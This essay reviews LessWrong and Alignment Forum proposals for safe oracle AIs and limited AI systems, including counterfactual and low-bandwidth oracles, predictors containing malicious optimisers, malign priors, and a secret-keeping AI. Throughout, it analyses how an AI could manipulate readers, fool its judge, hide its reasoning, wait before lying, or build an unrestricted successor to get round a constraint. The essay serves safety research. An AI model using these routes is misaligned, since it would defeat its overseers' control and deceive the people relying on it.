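# Donald Hobson's proposals for oracles and limited AI systems

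## Who Donald Hobson is and what an oracle AI is

Donald Hobson is a mathematician who writes about AI safety on LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and the risks of AI, and on the Alignment Forum, its companion site for technical work. Hobson's profile lists a master's degree in mathematics from Cambridge and postgraduate study at Edinburgh. The posts take between one and six minutes to read and cover AI designs, voting systems, programming languages and occasional theorems. The twenty posts from April 2022 to February 2025 have between 5 and 52 points (the forum's tally of readers' votes), with a median of 15, and between 0 and 25 comments, with a median of 4. By comparison, the most popular entry in LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, an index of posts on question-answering AI, has 684 points. Low scores are weak evidence against an idea, but they do mean that few people have looked for its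 flaws. Hobson often points out flaws first. For example, *Instrumental ignoring AI, Dumb but not useless* begins by calling its proposal "yet another unworkable agent design that uses infinite compute".

### Why people proposed oracles

Much of this work draws on an older idea, the oracle, which is an AI built only to answer questions, with no other way of acting on the world. Oracles are appealing because they seem to leave each step to a person, who can distrust the answer and do nothing, whereas an AI that trades shares or runs a laboratory can do damage at every step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name. Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg later examined the idea and, according to LessWrong's summary, cautiously concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI free to act.

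People who reinvent the idea tend to add that such a machine would need no goals because it would just answer questions. Yudkowsky (2008) disputes this in *Dreams of Friendliness*. Very few of the strings of text a computer could print in reply to a hard question are correct answers. To print one reliably, the machine has to choose good methods, gather the information it lacks and perhaps improve its own code. That makes it a powerful optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some goal. Such a search may also find solutions its builders never imagined. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a universe tiled with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions. The machine might also turn the matter outside its box into computers, because more computing power would improve its answers.

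Yudkowsky answers two common proposals for making an oracle safe. The first is to lock the AI in a box so that it can only talk, but a clever enough talker could persuade people to open the box. The second is to give the AI a goal of having no effect on the world except through its answers, with infinite negative utility for any breach. Any computation moves electrons and spins disks, which pull very slightly on everything nearby, so every option open to the AI scores minus infinity and the goal gives it no reason to choose one over another. Yudkowsky concludes that getting the goal right is a large and unsolved part of the safety problem, not that building an oracle is impossible.

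The first half of this argument is convincing, since good answers to hard questions do take powerful search. The second half needs the extra premise that the search considers what an answer will do to the world as well as whether it is right, and some very powerful searches consider only the latter. In a 2025 comment, Hobson imagined an incredibly fast program for 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle about whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The program could prove theorems if combined with a proof checker, or design wings if combined with an airflow simulator, and its scoring would not depend on who reads the result. But a question about the actual world can require the machine to predict how readers will react to its answer, as when somebody asks what a company will earn next year and investors will see the answer.

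### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepted that oracles could be dangerous and tried to remove their incentive to escape. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that escaping from confinement brings it the highest possible reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its escape. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle would give an answer that lets it escape. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer would remove that incentive, but without further changes to the design, the oracle would also have no reason to answer well.

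Their counterfactual oracle gets round this with a lottery:

1. The users ask about something a machine can measure later, such as a profit, and the oracle gives a number.
2. With some small probability, chance hides the number from everybody. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this event an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only afterwards do people read the number.
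4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the number. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value and rewards the oracle for coming close.

The reward in the last step has to follow a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average reward when the forecaster reports its true expectation. Minus the squared error is one such rule. Let F be the true value and o the oracle's answer. The average of (F − o)² equals the variance of F plus (the mean of F − o)². After an erasure, nobody has seen o, so o cannot affect the mean or variance of F, and the oracle maximizes its average reward by setting o equal to the mean. When people do read the answer, both terms can depend on o. An oracle rewarded on those occasions could increase its reward by making the world more predictable, as well as by predicting it.

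For example, suppose a quantity will be 1 if nobody reads the oracle's answer, and 1 + x/2 if people read the answer x. An oracle scored on read answers might begin with 1 and see the quantity come out at 1.5. It then tries 1.5 and sees 1.75, and tries 1.75 and sees 1.875. The error halves each time, and the oracle settles on 2, the only answer that is still correct when people read it (1 + 2/2 = 2). This is a self-confirming prediction. An oracle scored only on unread answers says 1, which is exactly right if nobody reads it, but the quantity comes out at 1.5 if people do.

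Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a version of this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. When people read the forecast, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. (An oracle scored on published forecasts would have had to forecast 10.5 to match the resulting profit.) The network learned only from forecasts that were erased unread, and its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. The experiment confirms the arithmetic, but it does not test the safety claim, because a network this simple could not have manipulated anybody.

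In the example with 1 and 2, only one answer confirms itself, and it is harmless. Real situations may have many such answers, and the score alone does not separate the good ones from the terrible ones. *Predicting perverse donors*, a LessWrong post, describes a manager who reads a profit forecast ten times the size of the company. The manager cancels every sound project and backs the one wild gamble that could earn so much, and with the new money the gamble pays off. In another version, the forecast is £192,116,518,914.20. Split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20 and turned into letters, it spells SUPERINT, a hint to build a superintelligence, which would then deliver the profit. Rewarding an oracle for accuracy on answers that people read is enough to encourage such forecasts, even if the oracle has no malice.

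The counterfactual design removes that reason but restricts how the oracle can be used. The automatic judge must be able to settle every question, so asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody actually runs the trial after an erasure. Users also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could foresee this, and its forecast would then describe a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

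The judge is also a weak point. During an erasure, the oracle can still gain by fooling whatever scores it, and the safety argument assumes that it can't fool the judge. In a discussion of *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, one participant asks how to make the judge and the container secure against a superintelligence, and is told that people are still working on it. Their security is a large assumption for a design that starts from an arbitrarily intelligent oracle.

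Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to oracles, brought out a less obvious problem. One entrant suggested asking for the message that the users would most want to send back from a week in the future, supposing the oracle had stayed silent. The same entrant then noticed that a hostile AI might arise in that future and write the message, which the oracle would faithfully pass on with no motive of its own. Another commenter pointed out that the hostile AI would have to sacrifice something in its own world for a gain in a different one, which it may or may not be built to do. The discussion produced a remedy for long chains of such messages, which was to stop using the oracle after an erasure for as long as its forecasts reach ahead, but a single message sent back remained a reasonable concern. The lottery therefore addresses the oracle's own incentives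 but not the influence of others on what it predicts.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a short list fixed in advance. In the extreme case, the list is "yes" and "no". A choice between two equally likely options conveys one bit of information, and three such choices distinguish 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. An answer from a list of eight therefore conveys at most three bits, too few for a persuasive speech, and it conveys fewer if the reader already expects some answers more than others.

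The three-bit limit applies only to the oracle's choice among the eight answers, so humans must write the list. If the oracle wrote the answers itself, each could be a thousand pages long, and the reader would receive all that text whichever answer the oracle selected. Even a short list is dangerous if one entry is an instruction that leads to the oracle's release, since three bits are enough to pick it out. The list is safe because people have checked every entry, which they can do because there are so few. Where a list would be too restrictive, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing anything shorter, which replaces a check people can carry out with a guess about what a superintelligence could do with a sentence.

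Safe answers can also combine into an unsafe one. Suppose the designers trust any five-bit message, but the question has 1,024 possible answers, so a full answer takes ten bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. The two may collude, each giving a half that is harmless by itself, unless the designers can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle. A single oracle that maximizes its total reward over many questions raises the same problem, so the design requires an oracle that maximizes only its reward for the current answer.

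The short list does not prevent self-confirming predictions. In the earlier example, a low-bandwidth oracle choosing from the whole numbers 1 to 8 picks 2, because people always read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise asking only questions whose best answer stays the best once people know it. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, as when an oracle picks the share that will rise most and investors rush to buy it.

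Within those limits, the design can handle some surprisingly vague questions. To find a promising research team, the users let the oracle pick one from a list. They fund that team and another drawn at random, then reward the oracle if they judge its pick the better of the two a year later. The entrant who worried about messages from the future found a milder form of that problem in this setup too. If a hostile AI is about to arise and one item on the list would stop it, the oracle does better by recommending something else, provided the hostile AI would later give it the maximum reward.

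### The other kind of oracle

Mathematicians use the word "oracle" for something quite different, and Hobson uses it in both senses. A computational oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could, such as whether any given program ever halts. No ordinary program can answer that in every case, because someone could then write a second program that uses the first to predict whether it will itself halt, and then does the opposite. Mathematicians suppose the device exists in order to study what would follow. A computational oracle has no incentives, and its answers are correct by definition, but they may still be dangerous. For example, someone might ask it for a program and get one that contains an AI.

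LessWrong's index mixes the two senses of "oracle", listing posts on halting oracles beside posts on safe questions for a superintelligence. It also includes Hobson's July 2020 cartoon guide to querying a "logical induction oracle" (4 points, 2 comments). Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or refuted. It is an ordinary algorithm, though too slow to be practical, and "oracle" in the guide means a black box that the rest of the procedure consults.

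### The proposals to come

- The malicious-predictor problem (July 2020) concerns what to do when the best available predictor contains an optimiser with aims of its own.
- The secret-keeping AI, from *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*, must act as if it did not know some chosen fact, such as a password.
- The instrumental ignoring AI (October 2022) acts so that anyone ignorant of its goal is equally ignorant of what it will do.
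- A narrow AI for formal logic (March 2023) would assist with research on the foundations of AI safety.
- A short comment in *All of Donald Hobson's Comments + Replies* suggests letting an AI optimise only through channels that people built for the purpose.

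## Predictors that contain an optimiser or affect what they predict

Armstrong's lottery acts through the oracle's reward, so it assumes that the reward determines the oracle's goals. If the designers find their predictor by searching through programs, the best one may contain an agent with goals that nobody chose. Hobson presented this possibility as a puzzle in *The best predictor is malicious optimiser problem* (July 2020) and asked readers for solutions.

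### The puzzle

A friendly AI, A, is trying to predict the next bits from a black box, B. A can use a computational oracle, O, which can search every possible program. A gives O a scoring rule based on whether a program halts, what it outputs and how long it takes. O returns the program with the highest score, or reports that no maximum exists. One of Hobson's rules gives zero to any program that fails to predict B and 1/n to a successful program with n internal states, so the smallest successful program, T, wins.

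A looks inside T and finds P, an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. P may be only part of T. For example, T might simulate the physics of a universe in which P runs on a computer. P has worked out that its world is part of a hypothesis that A is considering. It controls T's output, understands how A thinks and has its own theory about B. It picks the predictions that will lead A to make paperclips in the real world, and it knows that A will trust T less after a wrong one. P therefore has a reason to predict B well until it expects a lie to produce more paperclips than keeping A's trust would.

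O's answer is correct, because A's query was for the smallest program that fits the data so far, and such a program can do anything on the next bit.

### Hobson's answers

Hobson lists five responses, plus a sixth that mixes them, and does not choose between them.

The simplest option is to use T anyway. It is the best predictor A has, and B might even be a computer running T. A also gives a few percent of its probability to other, longer programs, which Hobson suggests should stop it from doing anything too bad if T is wrong. Whether it does depends on the stakes. Suppose the next bit tells A whether a switch is safe, and flipping an unsafe switch loses 100 units. T has 95% of A's probability and predicts that the switch is safe, while honest programs with the other 5% predict that it isn't. If flipping a safe switch gains 1 unit, the average result of flipping is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 =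 −4.05, so A doesn't flip it. If flipping a safe switch gains 10 units, the average is +4.5, so A does. P knows how A thinks, so it can tell the truth until a case like the second one arises.

A could instead find the part of P that predicts B and separate it from the part that optimises for paperclips. P can evidently predict B, so the knowledge is somewhere inside it. But if P is something like a human brain inside a simulation of quantum mechanics, there may be no clean way to separate the two parts.

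A can avoid the surgery by discarding T and every other hypothesis that tries to manipulate A. This fails if B really is simulating T, because A has then discarded the correct hypothesis.

Hobson's fourth idea is to change the scoring rule so that programs like T never win, perhaps by rewarding speed more heavily or using a different model of computation. Hobson asks how much probability a malicious optimiser needs before it causes damage. In the switch example, a P with 5% of A's trust could get the switch flipped if flipping a safe switch gained more than 1,900 units, because the expected gain would then exceed the expected loss (0.05 × 1,900 = 0.95 × 100). Lowering P's share makes dangerous situations rarer, but any share above zero is dangerous if the stakes are high enough.

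The fifth response is to use T for as long as P means to predict honestly, and stop using T as soon as P plans a lie. If P thinks "B will output x, and saying so will win A's trust", A accepts the prediction. This is easier for A than cutting P apart, because A only has to read P's expectation and compare it with what P reports. A does have to read the expectation precisely, because a P that expects an event with probability 0.72 and reports 0.70 has already started to steer.

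### Opposed twins, fast programs and proofs

In *All of drocta's Comments + Replies*, the commenter drocta suggested reversing P's goal, which might be easier than extracting a belief from it. A would make a second copy of T in which a paperclip minimiser, P′, replaces P. It would then either use a prediction only when both versions of T agree, or average their predictions. Any attempt by P or P′ to influence the number of paperclips should cancel the other's.

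Hobson replied that the goals would have to be exactly opposed. If some borderline object counts as a paperclip for P but not for P′, both goals would favour filling the universe with it. Reversing a goal may also be hard, as it would be with a human's values. Even when the goals are exactly opposed, one of the pair can gain by disagreeing. If hearing the truth about B would lead A to do something that makes ten more paperclips, P′ does better by disagreeing, and if it would lead to ten fewer, P does. The pair has a reason to agree only where the answer makes no difference to the number of paperclips. Averaging their estimates is no better if one pushes every estimate up and the other pushes it down. Hobson added that A must also cope with adversaries that are "deluded and half mad", whose lies need not cancel out.

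drocta also developed the idea of rewarding speed. If P lives on a computer inside simulated physics, a program that runs P's computer directly, without the physics, will be faster than T, and P's model of B may be faster still. A could therefore search only among programs faster than T. Both of these would qualify, and drocta expected P's model of B to have a shorter description than the whole of P, which would favour the model without the agent, but allowed that it might not. Hobson agreed and pointed out where a pure preference for speed leads. The fastest program that produces a given string just prints it, which tells A nothing about the next bit. The rule has to balance length against speed, and nobody in the discussion found a balance that provably excludes P.

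Another commenter on *The best predictor is malicious optimiser problem* thought the set-up contradicted itself, because someone who can ask an oracle to predict itself can also ask it to do the opposite of what it predicts. Hobson answered that there is only one oracle, that it returns ordinary programs, and that its answer does not depend on itself. P may try to predict what A will do, but nothing guarantees that it will succeed. The commenter acknowledged misreading the question.

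That leaves it unclear how P, with less computing power than A, could understand A well enough to manipulate it. Hobson says only that P can reason about A "in the abstact". This is more plausible given Hobson's later comment, on a different problem, that the halting problem is a worst-case result and most agents are not maximally hard to predict. Hobson recalled a paper in which two agents each search through all proofs shorter than 10^100 symbols for a proof of "if I cooperate, then they cooperate", and cooperate if they find one. Neither has to run the other from start to finish. In a related exchange, the commenter JBlack argued that two agents can't fully verify each other's reasoning even with each other's source code, because each would in effect be proving its own consistency, which no consistent system of arithmetic can do. But P can do harm with a good guess about A, even without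 proof.

Two comments proposed interactive proofs, in which a weak checker, Arthur, asks a powerful but untrustworthy wizard, Merlin, random questions that will almost certainly expose a false claim. One comment suggested that A promise P a few paperclips in return for such proofs, but warned that an AI aligned with humans should not make deals with malicious superintelligences at all. Hobson thought the protocols irrelevant because A is the stronger party. It is running P and can read and change it at will.

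### Can A read P?

Most of Hobson's answers depend on that last point. drocta noted that P would want its thoughts to be unreadable, so that nobody could build P′. Hobson doubted that P could do this: "It is impossible to obfuscate arbitrary code."

The remark is based on a narrower theorem. Cryptographers have proved that no single method can scramble every program so that the scrambled version reveals only what people could learn by running it. The proof constructs peculiar programs on which any such method fails. The theorem doesn't rule out P hiding just its own program. A scrambled program could also reveal something without revealing its plans.

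Hobson could make a better argument from A's resources. Ordinary encryption works because an attacker can't try every key, but A could ask O to find the key if it had some way to recognise the right one. A would then have the unscrambled code of a mind, but would still have to understand it.

People in A's position would have a much harder time. In a 2025 comment, Hobson considered whether humans could catch an AI's harmful plans by reading its internal simulation of the future. In his optimistic case, the simulation is built from known physics, and viewers can put a virtual camera and microphone anywhere in it. They could still miss subtle harms because the world is too big to watch all of it. In the worst case, the whole AI is one encrypted black box, from input data to output action. The confident reply of 2020 therefore holds, if at all, only for an A with vastly more computing power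 than P.

### The debate over malign priors

Hobson's puzzle is a version of an argument by the AI researcher Paul Christiano about Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that needs unlimited computing power. The method considers every program that could have produced the data so far and combines their predictions of what comes next, giving a program n bits long a starting weight of about 2^−n. These starting weights are called the prior. AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hobson mentions, uses this method to choose its actions. Christiano argued that the prior is "malign", meaning that some of the heavily weighted programs contain agents who would use the programs' predictions to influence whoever relies on the method.

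*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives the example of a person who will think in a sealed room for a year and then write down the result. A good predictor could supply that result now. Whoever controlled the prediction would control advice that people had good reason to follow.

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, illustrates the argument with two universes. Predictoria contains the people making a prediction. Adversaria contains a civilisation that runs many copies of Predictoria and interferes with them just after important decisions. A program for the real Predictoria has to specify its laws of physics, its starting conditions and where the observations occur. A program for one of the copies specifies Adversaria's laws, its starting conditions and where the copy is running. The commenter Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes,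 supposes that both universes have the same laws. If the other two parts are also about the same length, each copy gets about as much weight as the original, and a trillion copies together get about a trillion times as much. The programs don't have to describe the simulators' technology, because it evolves from the starting conditions. A long run of normal observations wouldn't rule out the copies, since the simulators could keep starting new ones from the latest untouched moment.

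Wyeth used to reject the argument because, if ideal reasoning takes the simulators seriously, everybody else should too, so it isn't an attack. Conversations at a conference at Carnegie Mellon, above all with Sam Eisenstat, partly changed Wyeth's mind. Solomonoff induction does not assume that it is running on a computer, or that its data come from anything alive. It allows for the possibility that they come from the inside of a star, so it has to use bits to specify a robot's sensors. If the simulators care only about decision-makers, much of that specification needs no extra bits. This error gives the Adversaria hypothesis an advantage that it would not get from a reasoner who knew it was part of the world.

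But the attack works only if Adversaria is simple, has vast computing power, and fairly early produces intelligent life that cares about influencing universes it can never visit. Its inhabitants may also have to coordinate with other would-be simulators. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice", and is unsure whether the question matters for AI safety.

The comments on Wyeth's post bear directly on Hobson's fourth answer. One participant proposed considering only programs below a certain length and running time, which would let a computer carry out the ideal in principle. If an honest program takes K bits to describe, the predictor gives it a starting weight of roughly 2^−K, so the predictor's total loss (measured in bits) would still exceed the honest program's by no more than about K. Another participant objected that a program with goals could wait as long as it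 liked before making its one useful false prediction. The arithmetic supports this objection. Giving a one-in-a-million chance to something that then happens adds only about 20 bits of loss. If K is 1,000, a limit that looks strict over a lifetime of predictions still allows 50 such errors, and P needs only one. The objector offered to pay perhaps $400 for a post showing that the limit rules out programs with goals.

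Others hoped decision theory would help. An agent might resolve never to do what simulators want, so that they gain nothing by simulating it. The reply was that an agent needs beliefs about its situation before it can apply such a policy, and that a malign hypothesis would look to the agent like a belief that most of the available actions will end terribly, rather than like something hostile.

A separate objection, raised in the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the attack needs a gap between the computing power required to run the predictor and the power required to understand it well enough to control it. Those who disagreed thought such gaps were common, since algorithms for the same task vary enormously in efficiency, but granted that the malign program must be more efficient than the search that found it. Hobson's puzzle assumes such a gap.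 It also lets A look inside a hypothesis, which a plain Solomonoff predictor cannot do, so the puzzle has more possible answers than the general argument.

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) makes its case without using program lengths. In its example, an honest oracle is asked whether humanity's president will, in ten years, approve of going to war with some aliens or of giving in to them. The oracle reasons that such an important question is probably simulated more often than it is really asked, and that the simulators probably share the aliens' values and will show it a satisfied president only if it recommends surrender, so it recommends surrender. Matolcsi blames the question, which asked for a probability when the humans cared about consequences. Suppose there are 1,000 simulations for each real case, but the real decision affects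 a million times as much as a simulated one. The real case then has a probability of about 0.1%, but it accounts for about 99.9% of what is at stake. Matolcsi also doubts that the problem will matter in the real world any time soon.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

In Hobson's puzzle, A's predictions don't affect B, so a lie eventually shows up as an error. That protection disappears when the prediction affects the outcome, as with the self-confirming forecasts of Armstrong's oracle. Suppose B reports whether a bank survives the week, and depositors read A's forecast. If A predicts failure, they withdraw their money and the bank fails, and if A predicts survival, they leave it there and the bank survives. P can pick whichever forecast leads to more paperclips and never be wrong, so a rule of dropping T at its first lie would never apply.

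Armstrong's lottery would help a little. If nobody reads the forecast, the bank survives, and A can count a prediction of failure as a mistake. But if the lottery hides only one forecast in a hundred, any given attempt by P has a 99% chance of not being counted as a mistake. The lottery also doesn't change P's motive, because P values its score only as a means to making paperclips.

### Asking for a paper from the future

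The same worry comes up with language models, which are trained to predict text. In an exchange about a design that pairs a language model with a separate system for proving theorems, Hobson asked which of the two was more likely to contain an optimiser with its own goals. The commenter Razied thought the language model was far more likely to. It can infer from its training data that humans had not solved alignment by 2023, so if someone asks it for a solution dated 2023, it should predict a failed attempt. If the paper is dated 2045 instead, a model that merely extrapolates mathematical progress might write something useful. A more capable model might infer that by 2045 only AIs could have written such a paper, and imitate one of them. If it predicted that those AIs would be hostile, it would produce a hostile paper. Razied added that hostile AIs would presumably not waste their time on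 alignment papers, so the paper's existence makes a friendly author more likely.

This is the worry about messages from the future that came up in *Contest*. Another entrant there wanted an oracle to predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum. Faced with the same objection, the entrant suggested predicting a private forum inside a safety team instead, which narrows the range of possible authors. Someone who dates a paper decades ahead to get work that nobody alive can write can't use this restriction.

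Hobson made two points in reply. The first was that training puts little pressure on a model to rule out a real solution to alignment. A model that gives probability p to the text that follows loses −log₂ p bits. If it gives a 50% chance to a genuine alignment paper and the training text continues with something else, this adds at most one bit to its loss each time such a prompt appears. The arithmetic is right, but it applies equally to sabotage. Giving a 50% chance to a subtly poisoned paper also adds at most one bit per prompt, while giving it a 0.1% chance adds about 0.0014. If such prompts are rare, the difference has little effect on the total loss, and what the model writes will depend on how it generalises from the rest of its training text.

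Second, the training data contains no real documents from after its cutoff date. Every text in it that is presented as coming from the future was made up, so a model that generalises well might treat "Cambridge, 2045" as the opening of a story. That would make Razied's hostile author less likely, but it would also defeat the purpose of the prompt, because a paper in a story only has to sound right.

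Hobson also suggested precautions for a scheme in which several models take turns choosing words. The models should start from different random weights, have slightly different sizes and training data, and run isolated from one another, which would make it harder for them to coordinate. These precautions don't help if every model makes the same inference about who will be writing papers in 2045, since they could then produce the same hostile text without communicating.

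Predicting human researchers instead of a finished paper would also be dangerous. In another thread, someone argued that anyone able to run simulated humans could have them spend thousands of subjective years on safety research. Hobson disagreed, because researchers in a perfectly realistic simulation might mistakenly build an unfriendly superintelligence, just as real ones might.

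## An AI that must act as if it did not know a secret

*Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*, which Hobson posted on LessWrong on 24 January 2021, describes an AI that may find out anything but must not act on one chosen fact. For example, it can watch somebody type a password but must then behave as if it hadn't. Hobson's suggestion of running several language models in isolation instead limits what each model can find out. Armstrong's low-bandwidth oracle limits how much an answer can convey about any subject, whereas the secret-keeping AI can say any amount, provided that nothing it does gives away the secret. Hobson had only just come up with the idea and warned that it "might not be fully thought out".

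### The rule

The design starts with a set of possible worlds, W, and a set of actions, A. A policy, P, gives the probability of each action in each world. The AI has a prior (a starting probability for each world) and a utility function, U, which assigns a number to each pair of world and action. Each policy's score is its average utility over all the worlds.

Some policies, such as "take an umbrella if it will rain tomorrow", are physically impossible because they depend on information the AI doesn't have. An ordinary agent of this kind picks the highest-scoring policy that is physically possible. Hobson adds a second test and has the AI pick the highest-scoring policy that passes both.

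In the second test, a function s gives the secret's value in each world. For example, s(w) might be the password in world w. Hobson wants zero mutual information between the AI's actions and s(w), which means that somebody who starts with the same prior as the AI and sees only its actions should never learn anything about the secret.

The formula in the post, which has to hold for every possible value t of the secret, is:

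E(U(w, P(w)) | s(w) = t) is constant.

This formula requires the AI's average utility to be the same whatever the secret is, which is a different condition. Hobson does not test the formula, but a keypad example shows the problem. Suppose a door has 10,000 equally likely codes, and the utility is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it doesn't. An AI that reads the code off a note and enters it passes because it gets 1 for every code, even though anyone watching learns the code. An AI that always enters 0000 gets 1 if the code is 0000 and 0 otherwise, so it fails, although it acts the same way whatever the code is and reveals nothing.

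The condition that Hobson's prose describes is about actions. For every action a, and any two values t and t′ of the secret:

Pr(a | s = t) = Pr(a | s = t′).

The AI that reads the note now fails, because it enters 1234 with probability 1 if that is the code and 0 if it isn't. The AI that always enters 0000 passes. Hobson's examples make sense only under this condition, so the formula is probably a slip. None of the comments pointed this out or challenged the idea on technical grounds. They were about the Alignment Forum's norms and the spelling "secrete".

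### A small working example

A month before Hobson's post, *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (Cundy and Ermon, 2020) framed nearly the same problem as a question about privacy. The agent in the paper maximises reward while keeping the mutual information between each action and a sensitive fact below a small limit.

In one test, a virtual assistant connects its owner to websites through one of four mirrors (copies of a site in different places). The fastest mirror depends on which of four internet addresses the owner has. Without the limit, the assistant always chose the fastest mirror, and each choice revealed about two bits, enough to identify the address. With the limit, it bought a VPN, a service that made every mirror reasonably fast, on the first of its ten turns and then used the same mirror every time, which reduced the information revealed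 almost to zero. Its total reward was 8.10, the most that any policy could earn without revealing the address. Another method, which added random noise to the assistant's learning, earned about 7.5 at its noisiest setting and still revealed more.

The experiment shows that an agent can follow such a rule and still be useful. But this agent faced only eight possible situations, and its designers could list them all.

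### What else the AI has to ignore

Hobson points out that if your password is likely to be your dog's name, the AI must also act as if it doesn't know what the dog is called. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names for the dog, and a 30% chance that the password is the dog's name rather than a random string of characters. When the AI calls the dog Rex, the probability that the password is "Rex" rises from about 0.03% to about 30%.

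Leaving the password out of the AI's input would not prevent this, because the AI could still learn the dog's name and use it. Cundy and Ermon give the example of a program that assigns work shifts. Even if it never has access to the employees' medical records, its choices can reveal who is ill, because it has data on their availability and performance, which may depend on their health.

Related information can also teach an AI much of what its designers left out. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained some models on a full range of proteins and others on the same data without viral proteins. Larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and the models trained without viral proteins still showed 36% of that improvement. If viral proteins were the secret,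 Hobson's rule would prevent an AI from using what it had learned about them from other proteins.

This makes the AI much less useful in Hobson's other applications. An AI that must act as if it had no detailed understanding of network protocols, the rules by which computers communicate, can't hack. Making the human genome the secret rules out a lot of biochemistry, and making human psychology the secret prevents the AI from brainwashing people. But the genome affects nearly everything about people. If the prior includes worlds where humans have a different genome and four legs, the AI can't design a chair for someone with two legs. An AI that can't act on any knowledge of psychology also can't tell which explanation people will find clear.

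### The burglar and the prior

How much the AI must ignore depends on its prior. In one of Hobson's examples, the secret is the design of a superweapon, and most of the worlds in the prior are flatlands, where both physics and the weapon's design are completely different. If the AI showed any sign of understanding ordinary physics, it would reveal that it isn't in a flatland, which would rule out every flatland design. It therefore has to hide its knowledge of basic physics.

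Another example is a door with a three-digit code. In every world, a burglar tries the codes from 0 to 500 until one works, and gives up if none does. A break-in therefore means that the code is 500 or lower. If the AI calls the police only when there is a break-in, the call reveals this, so the rule forbids it.

Hobson's remedy is to add worlds where the burglar starts at 999 and works down to 501. Only the burglar who counts up gets in if the code is 200, and only the one who counts down gets in if it is 800. If the two kinds of world are equally likely, every code has a one-half chance of a break-in, so the AI can call the police.

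The two kinds of world have to be exactly balanced. If 90% of burglars count up, the chance of a break-in is 90% for a low code and 10% for a high one. Suppose the AI knows which way the burglar counted and never raises a false alarm. The best it can do is report every burglar who counted down and one in nine who counted up. The chance of a call is then 10% for every code, but most break-ins go unreported. The AI's usefulness depends on a detail of its prior that is unrelated to how dangerous the burglars are.

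Hobson expected agents with bounded utility to care little about very unlikely worlds. Under the exact rule, such worlds can still matter a lot, because the rule applies to every value of the secret, however improbable. Suppose the code has a one-in-a-billion chance of being 777, which always keeps burglars out, and that under every other code they break in half the time. If the AI can't see the code, it can't tell a quiet night under 777 from any other quiet night, so its chance of calling the police under 777 is the same as its chance on any quiet night. The rule requires the same overall chance under the other codes, where half the nights have a break-in. The AI must therefore call equally often whether or not there is a burglar, which makes its calls useless.

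A small allowance like Cundy and Ermon's solves this problem, because mutual information weights each value of the secret by its probability. But it also lets rare, serious leaks through. An AI that types out a 20-bit password one time in a million, and otherwise does nothing, leaks only 0.00002 bits on average.

### Getting something else to use the secret

Hobson's first objection to the design is that it is "not stable under self modification". If the secret is unrelated to programming, as a password is, the AI can replace itself with an unrestricted AI that doesn't know the secret but can learn it. The AI would write the same code whatever the password was, so writing it passes the test. The new AI then reads the password and uses it. An agent that cares only about a limited period has a similar loophole if it can build a successor without that limit.

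The AI may not need to rewrite itself. The request "please type in the password on that note" is the same for every password, so the rule allows it, because the rule limits what the AI's actions reveal but not what they cause. The designers could count the successor's actions as the AI's own, but then they would have to decide whether to count the actions of a person who follows the AI's advice, which Hobson's definitions don't settle.

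### Independent until you know a third thing

Hobson added another flaw in an edit to the post. It uses XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. Let s be a secret bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let c be the result of a fair coin flip. The AI outputs s XOR c, and four cases are equally likely:

| Secret s | Coin c | Output s XOR c |
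|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 half the time whether s is 0 or 1, so it is independent of the secret and the AI passes the test. But anyone who saw the coin can work out s from the output. For example, if the coin was 1 and the output is 0, s must be 1.

Hobson notes that this works only if the AI never writes down the coin flips. If it did, its actions would include both pieces. The flaw is general, because somebody could turn any secret-keeping AI into an ordinary one by adding a source of randomness to the input and an XOR to the output.

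The burglar example has the same structure, although Hobson doesn't point this out. When the two kinds of burglar are equally common, a police call alone reveals nothing about the code. But a neighbour who saw the burglar start at 0 learns from the call that the code is 500 or lower. The AI reveals this just by reporting a break-in, without using any trick.

Hobson suggests fixing this by requiring that the output carry no information about the secret "even when conditioned on an arbitrary function of the input". This blocks the XOR trick, because the coin is part of the input. Hobson does not test the requirement further, and it also blocks nearly everything else. Suppose the input is two independent fair bits, s and r, where s is the secret and r says whether it is raining. An AI that outputs r gives a harmless weather report, but the requirement forbids it, because s XOR r is also a function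 of the input, and anyone who knows it can work out s from r.

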